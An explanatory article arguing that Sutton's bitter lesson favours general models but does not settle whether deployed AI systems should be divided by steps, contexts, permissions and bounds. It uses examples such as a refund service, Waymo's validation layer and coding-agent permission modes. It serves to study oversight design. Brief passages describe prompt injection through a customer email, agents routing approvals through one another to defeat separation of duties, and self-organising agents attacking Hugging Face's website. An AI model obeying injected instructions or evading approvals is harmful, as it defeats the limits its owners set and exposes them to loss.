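# General model training and modular deployment: what the bitter lesson does and does not imply

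## The bitter lesson and the two claims drawn from it

In artificial intelligence (AI), the bitter lesson is the observation that general methods that draw on growing computing power overtake, in the long run, methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, named it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. People who build products on large language models now cite it to defend training one general model instead of many specialized ones, and to argue that developers should not split up such a model's work once it is in use.

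### Sutton's thesis and his reason for it

Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributes this to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers, he argues, work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys almost three times as much computation after a three-year project, 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Methods that improve with computation benefit from all of this growth, while hand-written rules benefit very little.

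Sutton grants that building in knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder to use more computation later.

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through sequences of possible moves and replies and scoring the position at the end of each. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to write down what strong players understand about the game. By Sutton's account they took the loss badly, objecting that brute-force search was not a general strategy and not how people play. The same pattern followed in Go some 20 years later, except that the programs also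 learned by playing against themselves.

Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million positions per second at its peak, but scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that it would have easily beaten a pure self-learning program built in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and shogi from only the rules, which supports Sutton. But Nielsen says the trouble is the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. Using expert knowledge was still the right choice for someone building a chess machine in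 1997.

Sutton finds the same sequence in speech recognition and computer vision, and sums it up in four steps:

1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying for the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

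The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history, and Sutton treats it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" which need not hold for the next 70 years. He also left open whether large language models are an example of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge through text that people wrote, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Anyone who cites the lesson in favour of today's language models is therefore relying on an example that Sutton does not fully accept.

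In each of his cases, Sutton compares two ways of building capability into an AI system. Either people write down what they know, or the program finds it out by search and learning. He judges them by how well the resulting program plays, transcribes or recognises. He does not discuss access rights, such as who may open which file or which actions need someone's approval, or how a company should organise a product around a finished model. The phrase "multiple agents" can mislead readers. It appears with space, objects and symmetries in his list of things that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about. The list is about how a program represents the world, not whether to split a product among several agents.

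### Training a model and deploying it

Today's language models are first trained and then deployed. In training, a developer runs vast quantities of text and practice tasks through a network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the output. In deployment, people use the model and its weights normally stay fixed. Sutton dislikes this arrangement. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two men have founded to build continually learning agents, he says of learning that "it's not a special phase". But the industry currently works this way, and both sides of the dispute about divided systems assume that it does.

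A deployed model takes an input and returns an output, and each such exchange is a call. A call by itself changes nothing in the world. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) notes that, in programming, a single chat completion cannot run the code it contains, inspect the data or react to an error. Other software, usually called a harness (or scaffold), has to do that. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the prompts, tools and control flow around the model. A tool is a function the harness makes available, such as a web search or a command that saves a file.

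Suppose a user asks an assistant app to move their dentist appointment to next week. The harness first calls the model with the request and a description of two tools, one that reads the calendar and one that sends email. The model outputs a short text that names the calendar tool and a range of dates. The harness looks up those dates and calls the model again with the calendar entries added to the input. The model then outputs text that names the email tool and contains a draft to the dentist. The model has produced only text, and it is the harness that sends the email, either immediately or after showing the user the draft and waiting for a click.

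Whoever wrote that harness made several decisions that the model's training had not settled. They could have left out the email tool, or given the second call only the free slots instead of the whole calendar. The deployment architecture consists of such decisions about which calls the harness makes, what information each call receives, what each may do and how they are connected. Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product* lists parts of a harness including instructions, tools, permissions, sandboxes (sealed-off environments that limit the damage a program can do), the state carried over between steps and the order of the steps. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) singles out five common components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. A developer can switch each one on or off, which already allows 32 different systems around the same model.

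These decisions stay open after training. *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*, a newsletter article on coding agents, reports that more than thirty harnesses came out in the first half of 2026 and converged on shared interfaces, so a developer can switch models by editing a line of configuration. According to the article, Claude Code holds every file edit until the developer approves it, and Codex CLI can run unattended for hours.

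### The two claims

The first claim is that one general model, trained end to end, outperforms models specialised for single tasks. A general model is one set of trained weights that performs many kinds of task. In end-to-end training, the developer adjusts all the trainable parts together to improve the final result, instead of building each part to its own specification.

The first claim is close to what Sutton wrote, but he was comparing methods, and a general method can produce a very specialised model, as DeepMind's MuZero did. Patel, relaying a point from the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested to Sutton that MuZero was a general framework but that DeepMind had to train a separate model for each game. Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that DeepMind had not set out to build one agent for all the games. The success of general methods therefore gives the first claim some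 support, but the claim also needs evidence about general models.

The second claim is that developers should not divide a deployed system built from a general model into roles, permissions and bounded calls. A role is a named set of instructions, information and limits that applies to some calls, such as those that review a draft. A permission is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what a call may read or do. A bounded call has a fixed scope, duration or budget, and control returns to the harness or a person when it ends.

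Sutton makes no such recommendation, but many people now draw something like it from his essay. The programmer Stanislav Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, summarises the essay as a warning that a larger model will outperform any "domain knowledge", "harness" or "workflow" that one adds on top. Zmiev adds the harness and the workflow to Sutton's argument, which is about domain knowledge. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes a mechanism in which models absorb functions of the harness into their weights and engineers then delete the redundant parts. In the research literature, Luo (2026) argues in *Freehand* that the bitter lesson "has now come to agent harnesses", and presents a harness that supplies a command line, a memory and a meter and leaves every other decision to the model. Luo limits the claim to strong models, and reports that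 lower-tier models still do better with their makers' own, more prescriptive harnesses.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, came to a similar view after a year of predicting that people would have to design organisations of AI agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he calls what happened instead "the Bitter Lesson applied to the org chart". His main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, on which thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours with very little human direction. This is an odd example for the second claim, because thousands of agents in separate groups are a divided system, even if humans mostly didn't plan how to divide the work. Mollick also warns that agents which organise themselves can go badly wrong, citing a group that attacked the website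 of the AI company Hugging Face.

Most of these examples concern workflows, prompts and the organisation of work. The full version of the second claim also covers permissions, and that part is further from what Sutton's essay argues.

### Why neither claim settles the other

A developer chooses a model, general or specialised, and also chooses whether to divide the deployment. All four combinations make sense.

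Real systems exist for the combinations that use a general model. Brilliantov and colleagues gave one model a single 24-hour session to work on a machine-learning problem, a set-up they call Malena. They also ran the same model with subagents and as three parallel sessions. They found no significant advantage in these divisions, and they invoke the bitter lesson for their wider finding that a plain session keeps up with elaborate harnesses. The engineer Lance Martin (2025) built a system for web research in which one call turned the user's request into a list of report sections, and a set of workers then researched and wrote the sections in parallel. When models got better at using tools, this rigid plan kept him from benefiting, so he removed much of it. He presents this as an application of the bitter lesson, though his revised system still uses several sub-agents to gather material, and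 only the writing has moved into one final step.

| | Undivided deployment | Divided deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **General model** | Malena: one session of a general model runs a whole machine-learning project | Martin's research system: one call plans, several workers gather material |
| **Specialised model** | A MuZero model for a single Atari game, which plays the game from start to finish | An invented clinic service: a speech model transcribes dictation, and a second model assigns billing codes and alone can write to the billing records |

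The first claim compares the two rows of the table, while the second compares the two cells of the top row. Either claim can hold without the other, as some made-up scores show. Suppose specialised models score 60 in either arrangement, and a general model scores 80 undivided and 90 divided. The first claim is then true, but the second is bad advice, at least for performance. Now suppose specialised models score 95, and a general model scores 80 undivided and 70 divided. The first claim is then false, but a developer who has only the general model would do well to leave it undivided. Inferring one claim from the other requires a further premise about why whatever makes general models win should also count against dividing them.

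The two claims are logically independent but can be connected in practice, because how a developer trains a model can affect which arrangements suit it. In experiments with a simulated delivery job, *AgentSpec* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a bare model, but that adding a structured memory after training did not consistently improve it further. Training with summaries of earlier steps in the input partly solved this problem. The paper recommends that developers optimise the model and its modular scaffold jointly. This would follow the spirit of the first claim by training towards the final result, though the resulting system would still be modular.

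*The Bitter Lesson for Agent Harnesses*, a blog post by the software vendor Traversal, contrasts software, which gets better as engineers add boundaries that limit the damage from a fault in one part, with AI, which has got better as researchers removed structure. Anyone who deploys a general model has inherited both habits. A developer who keeps a design that rivals have profitably dropped also risks losing customers, money or time. Does the competition that favours general models also penalise divided deployment?

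## One general model against specialised models

The first claim joins two properties, generality and end-to-end training, but a system can have either without the other. A network trained end to end to turn camera images into steering commands would only be able to drive. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a system for programming contests built around a general language model, gpt-oss-120b. Software collects many candidate programs from the model, groups those that behave alike and ranks the groups. The researchers designed these steps themselves instead of training the whole system together.

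People use "specialised" for a model trained from scratch on one task, a general model with extra training in one field, and a product that gives a model access to medical or legal sources. Many of the specialised systems below began as general models, so their successes are partly due to general training.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that relied on hand-made contest strategies with a later, more general model. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI gave it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers then wrote a procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students that splits each problem into subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem:

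1. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote test inputs, 256 per subtask, and the software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. The software scored each group with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the penalties on earlier years' problems.
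4. It submitted the top program from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

For o3, the later model, OpenAI dropped nearly all of this. It gave the model the whole problem, collected 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI also estimated each system's rating on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
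|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi without the hand-made selection | 1807 | 156 (50 random submissions) |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. CodeForces ratings resemble chess Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo formula a competitor with a 510-point lead finishes ahead about 95% of the time. OpenAI attributes the result to strategies that o3 learned in training. On problems where answers are hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program, slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. This check replaces part of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi.

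The comparison changes several things at once, however. OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer training data. OpenAI doesn't report running o3 with the o1-ioi procedure, so it is unclear whether the procedure had become useless or was only unnecessary for a gold medal. Some selection also remained. Someone chose the rule of submitting the 50 programs that took the most computation to generate, and on CodeForces a learned scoring function ranked more than a thousand samples per problem.

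The hand-made procedure added 407 points to the rating of the older model, o1-ioi, about three times the 134 points it gained from extra training on code. When OpenAI raised the submission limit to 10,000 per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection, so it could already write winning programs and mostly fell short in selecting them. These results fit Sutton's account, but they don't show that the procedure would have held o3 back.

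Contest-specific engineering has stayed competitive. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two of NVIDIA's general models on contest problems and added a refinement loop called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, the software submits ten dissimilar ones, and the scores go into the input for the next round. On the IOI 2025 problems, the larger model scored 304 with a single sample and 502 after five rounds. The team then built a version for IOI 2026, which scored 535.4 out of 600 under contest time limits, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

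General models were still stronger at a single attempt. GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the available points on IOI 2025, against 50.7% for the larger specialised model. Finding out what the specialised training contributes at the top would require putting GLM-5.2 through the same five rounds. Ficek and colleagues did drop one part of the older approach, in which people divided each problem into subtasks by hand. They instead show the model all the subtasks and let it choose which to work on, which they say takes far fewer programs per problem.

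### Tools for doctors and lawyers

Two studies from June 2026 reached different conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from general models or from specialised medical tools. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. The general models did better on 500 questions from public benchmarks. Peer reviewers objected that these models had trained on the answers, so the team added 100 real questions from physicians and had twelve physicians grade the responses blind. The general models again did better. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study.

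In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with newer models. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions, each in the physician's own specialty. Each system's accuracy score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of verification.

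Each study took its real questions from the winning side's users. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from an institutional version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may well ask different tools different questions, which could have favoured the winner in each study. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for the second study, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. However, OpenEvidence still led by a smaller margin on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, though less strongly.

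The second study has the stronger design, with many more graders and specialists judging their own field. But it compares whole products, so OpenEvidence's advantage could come from its model's weights or from the software and sources around them. The general models had web search but very little medical prompting. Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage to engineering and customisation, and don't conclude that general models can't do the job.

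In law, general and specialised tools have scored closer together. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools on 200 questions about US law. All four scored within four points of each other, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But the legal tools led ChatGPT by six points on authoritativeness, a difference that Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* calls material because lawyers have to verify the answers they receive. The products may have changed in the year since the test.

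### What sharing one model saves

A general model can be the better investment even where it scores no higher than specialised models, because many tasks share the cost of training it. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, illustrates this with invented figures in reply to Eric Drexler's picture of an economy of separate AI services. Suppose that training a model from scratch to automate any one task, such as translation or driving, costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

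For a single task, both routes cost $1 trillion. Each further task adds $1 trillion with separate models but only $1 billion with a general model, so a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion by the first route and $1.099 trillion by the second. Barnett infers that automation would arrive for many tasks at once instead of one at a time, and that only a few firms could afford to supply the underlying models.

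The saving depends on the figures. If a separate model cost only $2 billion, a company would need 999 tasks before the general model broke even. Companies do reason as Barnett does, though. Alex Kendall runs Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says Wayve needs to spread its costs over one large model, because building a separate network for every application would overload the company.

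Barnett's example is about training and ends with many adapted models. He expects companies to compress each one after adapting it, because a general model costs more to run. Suppose a general model costs one cent per call and a small one costs a tenth of a cent. If the small model costs $900,000 to build, the savings cover that cost after 100 million calls. A company that sorts billions of messages a year would recover the cost within weeks, while a law firm with a few thousand questions would never recover it.

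### Small models and scientific fields

Small specialised models can save a lot of computation. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3. MedGemma beat much larger general models on some tasks involving medical images, though larger models often did better on other tasks. Its smallest version needed 500 times less computation than the model that used the most in the comparison. MedGemma lost only a little of Gemma's general ability, which matters for a tool that has to follow ordinary instructions as well as read scans. The smaller contest model of Ficek and colleagues uses 3 billion parameters (weights) at a time, yet with a single sample it outscored an unadapted NVIDIA model that uses 55 billion, by 48.5% to 45.5%.

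In several scientific fields, specialised models still matched or beat the best general ones in the second half of 2026. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on problems from materials research. The strongest general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7%. Training a much smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, specifically on materials science raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%. Its lead over Astra is within the margin of error, so the two are tied.

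Some scientific answers are also awkward to express as text, such as the three-dimensional shape of a protein or the outline of an object in an image. *S1-Omni* (2026) presents a science model with a shared reasoning core and separate output components that produce such answers directly. In its developers' own tests, the model won 95.5% of comparisons with GPT models and 83.3% with Gemini models. Every system received only text and images, so the general models had to read molecules and proteins as strings of characters. The results are good evidence for specialised outputs on such tasks, though a general model that could call scientific software might do better.

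Other results favour general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about visual evidence from experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four science models averaged 25.0%, and the best of those four reached 29.0%. The paper suggests that the questions demand broad skill with images and evidence more than subject knowledge. But these averages don't separate the effect of specialising from the quality of the base model. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem in astronomy, where nobody had adapted the strongest current general models, so the astronomy models it tested were built on different ones.

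A cleaner test compares an adapted model with the model it came from. *Medmarks* (2026) makes this comparison in medicine and finds gains on most of its datasets. It also shows that newer general models can quickly catch up. On one part of the benchmark, a newer general model narrowly beat one of the medical models, with an average win rate of 0.559 against 0.552, although the medical model still led on open-ended questions, by 0.476 to 0.413. Biology may be moving in the same direction. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that general models identify protein features well above chance, but it does not compare them with specialised tools.

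*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, finds that smaller specialised models often outperform large general ones in scientific work. It attributes this partly to general models using much of their capacity on web text and casual conversation. That may be right, but many specialised models were themselves first trained on the same web text. The evidence favours starting with a general model. Whether to specialise it afterwards depends on how many calls the developer expects, what form the answers take and how soon a better general model will arrive.

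### End-to-end training in automated driving

End-to-end training is a separate issue, and automated driving is a good example because its developers began with clearly separated parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses a path for the car. Traditionally, engineers built each part to its own specification and connected them through hand-designed interfaces.

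If a perception system misplaces a parked car across an empty street by half a metre, the error is harmless, but the same error could be fatal with a cyclist right next to the vehicle. Training perception only to locate objects accurately penalises both errors equally. Joint training penalises each error according to its effect on the driving.

Call the sensor data *x*, the description of the scene *z*, the forecast *y* and the planned path *p*. The developer scores the path with a loss *L*, a number that rises as the driving gets worse. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of any weight *w* in the perception part on the final loss:

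dL/dw = dL/dp × (∂p/∂z + ∂p/∂y × dy/dz) × dz/dw

The bracket contains two terms because the description affects the path both directly and through the forecast. Backpropagation works backwards through such a formula to compute gradients, which show how to adjust each weight. The description *z* stays in the system throughout, and engineers can still read it. They only have to build the interface from quantities that can vary smoothly, such as positions and probabilities, because a hard yes or no would block the gradient.

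Joint training alone does not ensure that *z* stays readable. Numbers that once meant "cyclist, two metres to the left" could drift into a code that people can't read but that still produces good driving. A developer can prevent this by adding a second loss that penalises wrong descriptions, though this makes the driving somewhat worse if the two aims conflict.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a joint design of this sort. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one component fuses data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar for quick reactions. A second component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The components exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning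 emerges in training, and gradients flow through the whole model. The model also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. Because the full model is too large for a car, Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour and deploys those.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) endorses much of the bitter lesson. The company replaced many narrow modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" would determine what is relevant. But it kept a separate validation layer in the car, which it calls "non-negotiable", that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block dangerous ones.

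Tesla presents its system as the alternative. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, explained the approach in a post on X on 25 October 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he contrasted rivals' separate modules for perception, planning and control with Tesla's single network, in which gradients flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. He also argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla's earlier modular system was "so much easier to debug", but that human values proved very hard to write down as code. A programmer would struggle, for instance, to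 specify how long to hold up traffic to give a cyclist more room.

The two companies train their driving models similarly, since both send gradients through the whole model. Elluswamy's objection to ill-defined boundaries is strongest when perception passes on only a hand-written list of objects, because whatever the list omits is lost. In Waymo's design, the embeddings can carry that information, and the structured description is mainly for checking. The companies disagree most clearly about what should happen to a path after the model proposes it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even the best models "still hallucinate".

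Both companies are describing their own products, and neither account is a controlled comparison. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have, but its cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the validation layer. Waymo doesn't say how often the layer overrides the driving model or whether the layer reads the sensors independently. The driving model supplies some of the signals for validation, and if the layer relied on those alone, it could miss a pedestrian whom the model had missed.

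Waymo trains its driving model jointly, keeps a readable interface inside it and deploys it under a separate check that can reject its output. This one example is enough to show that a jointly trained model can be deployed as part of a divided system.

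## What it means to divide a deployed system

Waymo's validation layer and the fixed plan in Martin's research system both divide a deployment, but in different ways. The validation layer limits what the car may do, no matter how the driving model produced its path, whereas Martin's plan set the order in which the model worked. A developer could sensibly drop the plan and keep the validation layer, so anyone who argues against dividing a system has to specify which kind of division they mean.

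### Four kinds of division

A developer can divide a deployed system in four ways:

1. Prescribed steps: the developer writes the order of work instead of letting the model choose it.
2. Separated contexts: different calls see different information. A call's context is everything in its input.
3. Permissions: limits on a call's access and actions, enforced outside the model.
4. Bounds: limits on a call's scope, duration or budget.

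Roughly, a permission determines which actions a call may take, and a bound determines how far the call may go before it hands back control. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, lists a delegated task's permissions, scope, budget and end time separately. Scope can be either a permission or a bound, depending on how the harness enforces it. If a call's scope is customer case 123, the harness enforces a permission when it refuses requests for any other case, and a bound when it ends the call as soon as case 123 closes.

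Prescribed steps and separated contexts divide the work, which affects how the system solves a task. Permissions and bounds limit the system's authority, which is what its owner allows it to do. A shop owner might not let a new cashier open the safe, even if the cashier is excellent at the job. Zhu and Cai (2026) draw the same distinction for AI in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. A model can lack any authority to act even if it reasons well, and a weak model can hold broad credentials.

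The two groups also need different tests. A developer can judge a division of work by whether it makes the results better or cheaper. The owner has to judge a limit on authority by what could happen without it, because the limit may never improve any result.

A role combines instructions, context, permissions and bounds under one name. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains how to define a role for a sub-agent, a separate series of calls that takes over a task from the main agent. The developer writes a file with a name, a description of when to use the sub-agent and some instructions, and can add a list of tools, a permission mode and a maximum number of turns. A code reviewer, for example, might get tools for reading and searching files but none for editing them. Only the name and description are compulsory, so a role can specify little else.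 A sub-agent whose file lists no tools inherits every tool available to sub-agents.

Security engineers usually mean something stricter. In role-based access control, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2026) recommends for agents, an organisation attaches permissions to roles such as "Compliance Reviewer" and assigns agents to those roles. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps the parts of the bundle separate. A persona holds the agent's instructions and personality, a grant lists what the agent may do, and a budget sets how many model calls it may make. An agent can edit its own copy of the persona but not its grant.

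### A refund service on one general model

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with a single general model. The harness first calls the model with the customer's email. This reading call has no tools and outputs an order number, a reason from a fixed list (damaged, late, wrong item or other) and the amount requested. A deciding call then receives these three fields, the order record and the shop's refund policy, but not the email. It can use a payment tool that allows one payment of up to $100 per order. If the deciding call proposes a larger refund, the harness passes the case to an employee, who approves or rejects the refund.

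This small service contains all four divisions. The developer prescribed the steps of reading, deciding and paying. The contexts are separate because only the reading call sees the email. Permissions are restricted by giving the reading call no tools and by the $100 cap. The bounds are the budget of one payment per order and the handover to the employee, which ends the model's part in the case. The same weights fill both the reading and deciding roles.

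The cap has a close counterpart in a real product. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a policy that lets only a user called John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The published policy tests whether the amount is below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool request against such policies and enforces them as written, regardless of what the model concludes or what the developer meant.

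With every division in place, the model can cost the shop at most $100 per order without an employee's agreement. The table shows what happens if the shop removes one division and keeps the rest.

| Division removed | Change in ability | Change in possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | The model can vary its approach, for example by having the email read again with a different question | None: still at most $100 per order |
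| Separated contexts | The deciding call can use details that the three fields leave out | Still at most $100 per order, but the customer's own words now reach the call that can pay |
| The reading call's lack of tools | None: reading an email takes no tools | Still at most $100 per order, but again the customer's words reach a call that can pay |
| The $100 cap | Large refunds go out at once | The model alone can pay any amount the shop's account holds |
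| One payment per order | The service can refund a second fault on the same order | Forty payments of $100 would cost $4,000 on one order |
| The employee | Refunds above $100 stop altogether, because the cap still blocks them | None, or slightly less |

Without the employee, nobody could pay a refund above $100, and without the cap, the model could pay it alone. With both in place, the model and the employee must act together. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three arrangements for a bank: a case handler who has no access to payments, one who can pay directly, and one who needs a payment reviewer. It measures how much a system can do and, separately, how many participants must cooperate to do it. A required approval can therefore make it harder for any one participant to act alone, even though the system as a whole can still do just as much.

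The employee's approval follows the principle of separation of duties, which says that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the principle is centuries older than computing and cites a warning that it breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. That could happen if the shop replaced the employee with a third call.

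Separated contexts don't fit neatly in their group, since they seem to protect the shop as well as organise the work. A customer might write in the email that the manager has already approved a full refund, or add a line addressed to the model. Models sometimes follow instructions they find in a document, a problem known as prompt injection. Such a line can influence the call that reads the email, but that call passes only an order number, a reason from a short list and an amount to the call that makes the decision. The separation makes a bad payment less likely but does not reduce the maximum loss.

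The separation also depends on what the deciding call is permitted to do. If that call had a tool for opening the mailbox, it could read the email itself. So the separation requires both dividing the work, by choosing what each call sees, and limiting authority, by preventing a call from fetching the rest.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes strict privilege separation, in which one agent reads the untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and another can take those actions but never sees the text or anything extracted from it. Ordinary software holds the first agent's output and inserts it only when the action takes place. The refund service is looser because the deciding call reads the fields, so a customer who lies convincingly about a broken vase can still get $100.

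### Hard cases

A deployment can be completely undivided even if it uses a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them, so a large model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. Training normally shapes the router and the experts together, and a developer who uses the finished model sends one input and gets one output. The harness can't show one expert the email and another the order record, or let one expert make payments and not another. Zhu and Cai separate the model from its harness, and a mixture of experts is a division within the model.

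Giving one model several role descriptions but identical access divides the work, sometimes only slightly. If a harness calls the model once as "planner" and once as "critic", the two calls see different instructions, but neither role limits authority. This arrangement is common. *ATC* (2026) observes that multi-agent systems usually express roles through prompts, workflow or memory, and don't check each message against the role of the agent that produced it.

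Chen and colleagues found that a role's name can be a poor guide to its access. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and worked out which ones each configuration of three coding agents could bring about. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan configuration that is mainly for planning, and its main agent can't use the ordinary tool for editing files. But Plan keeps the command line, which can also change files, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as OpenCode's Build configuration. Even OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, which is meant for looking around a codebase, could bring about all 537 alone. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, removes the command line, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 in the ordinary modes to 76.

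Giving copies of one model different role names doesn't make their checks independent either. Zhu and Cai point out that the copies share training data, and often prompts and sources, so their errors tend to coincide. A critic that sees the same misleading context as the agent it reviews may well make the same mistake. In the refund service, a "fraud checker" that received only the same three fields would add little.

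The reverse case is a single agent that does all its work in one context, inside a sandbox. Its work is undivided because it chooses its own steps and sees everything it has gathered, but its authority is limited because the sandbox blocks access to files or network connections outside a set area. The Malena session of Brilliantov and colleagues is another good example of undivided work under a limit, in this case 24 hours.

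Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows that an assistant's authority can change while its work stays undivided. In Codex's most permissive mode, one assistant could bring about all 599 of Chen and colleagues' outcomes alone. In the mode that asks for approval, 597 remained possible, but 279 of them also needed the user. The second claim is an objection to permissions, so it also applies to Codex's approval mode and sandbox, even though neither splits up the model's thinking.

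An agent that creates its own sub-agents is harder to classify. The work is divided, but the model chose the division, so there are no prescribed steps. Whether authority is also divided depends on which permissions the harness gives the sub-agents. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions, so each new one holds the same authority. Gemini CLI's Investigator sub-agent gets only part of the main agent's access and could cause only outcomes that involve reading.

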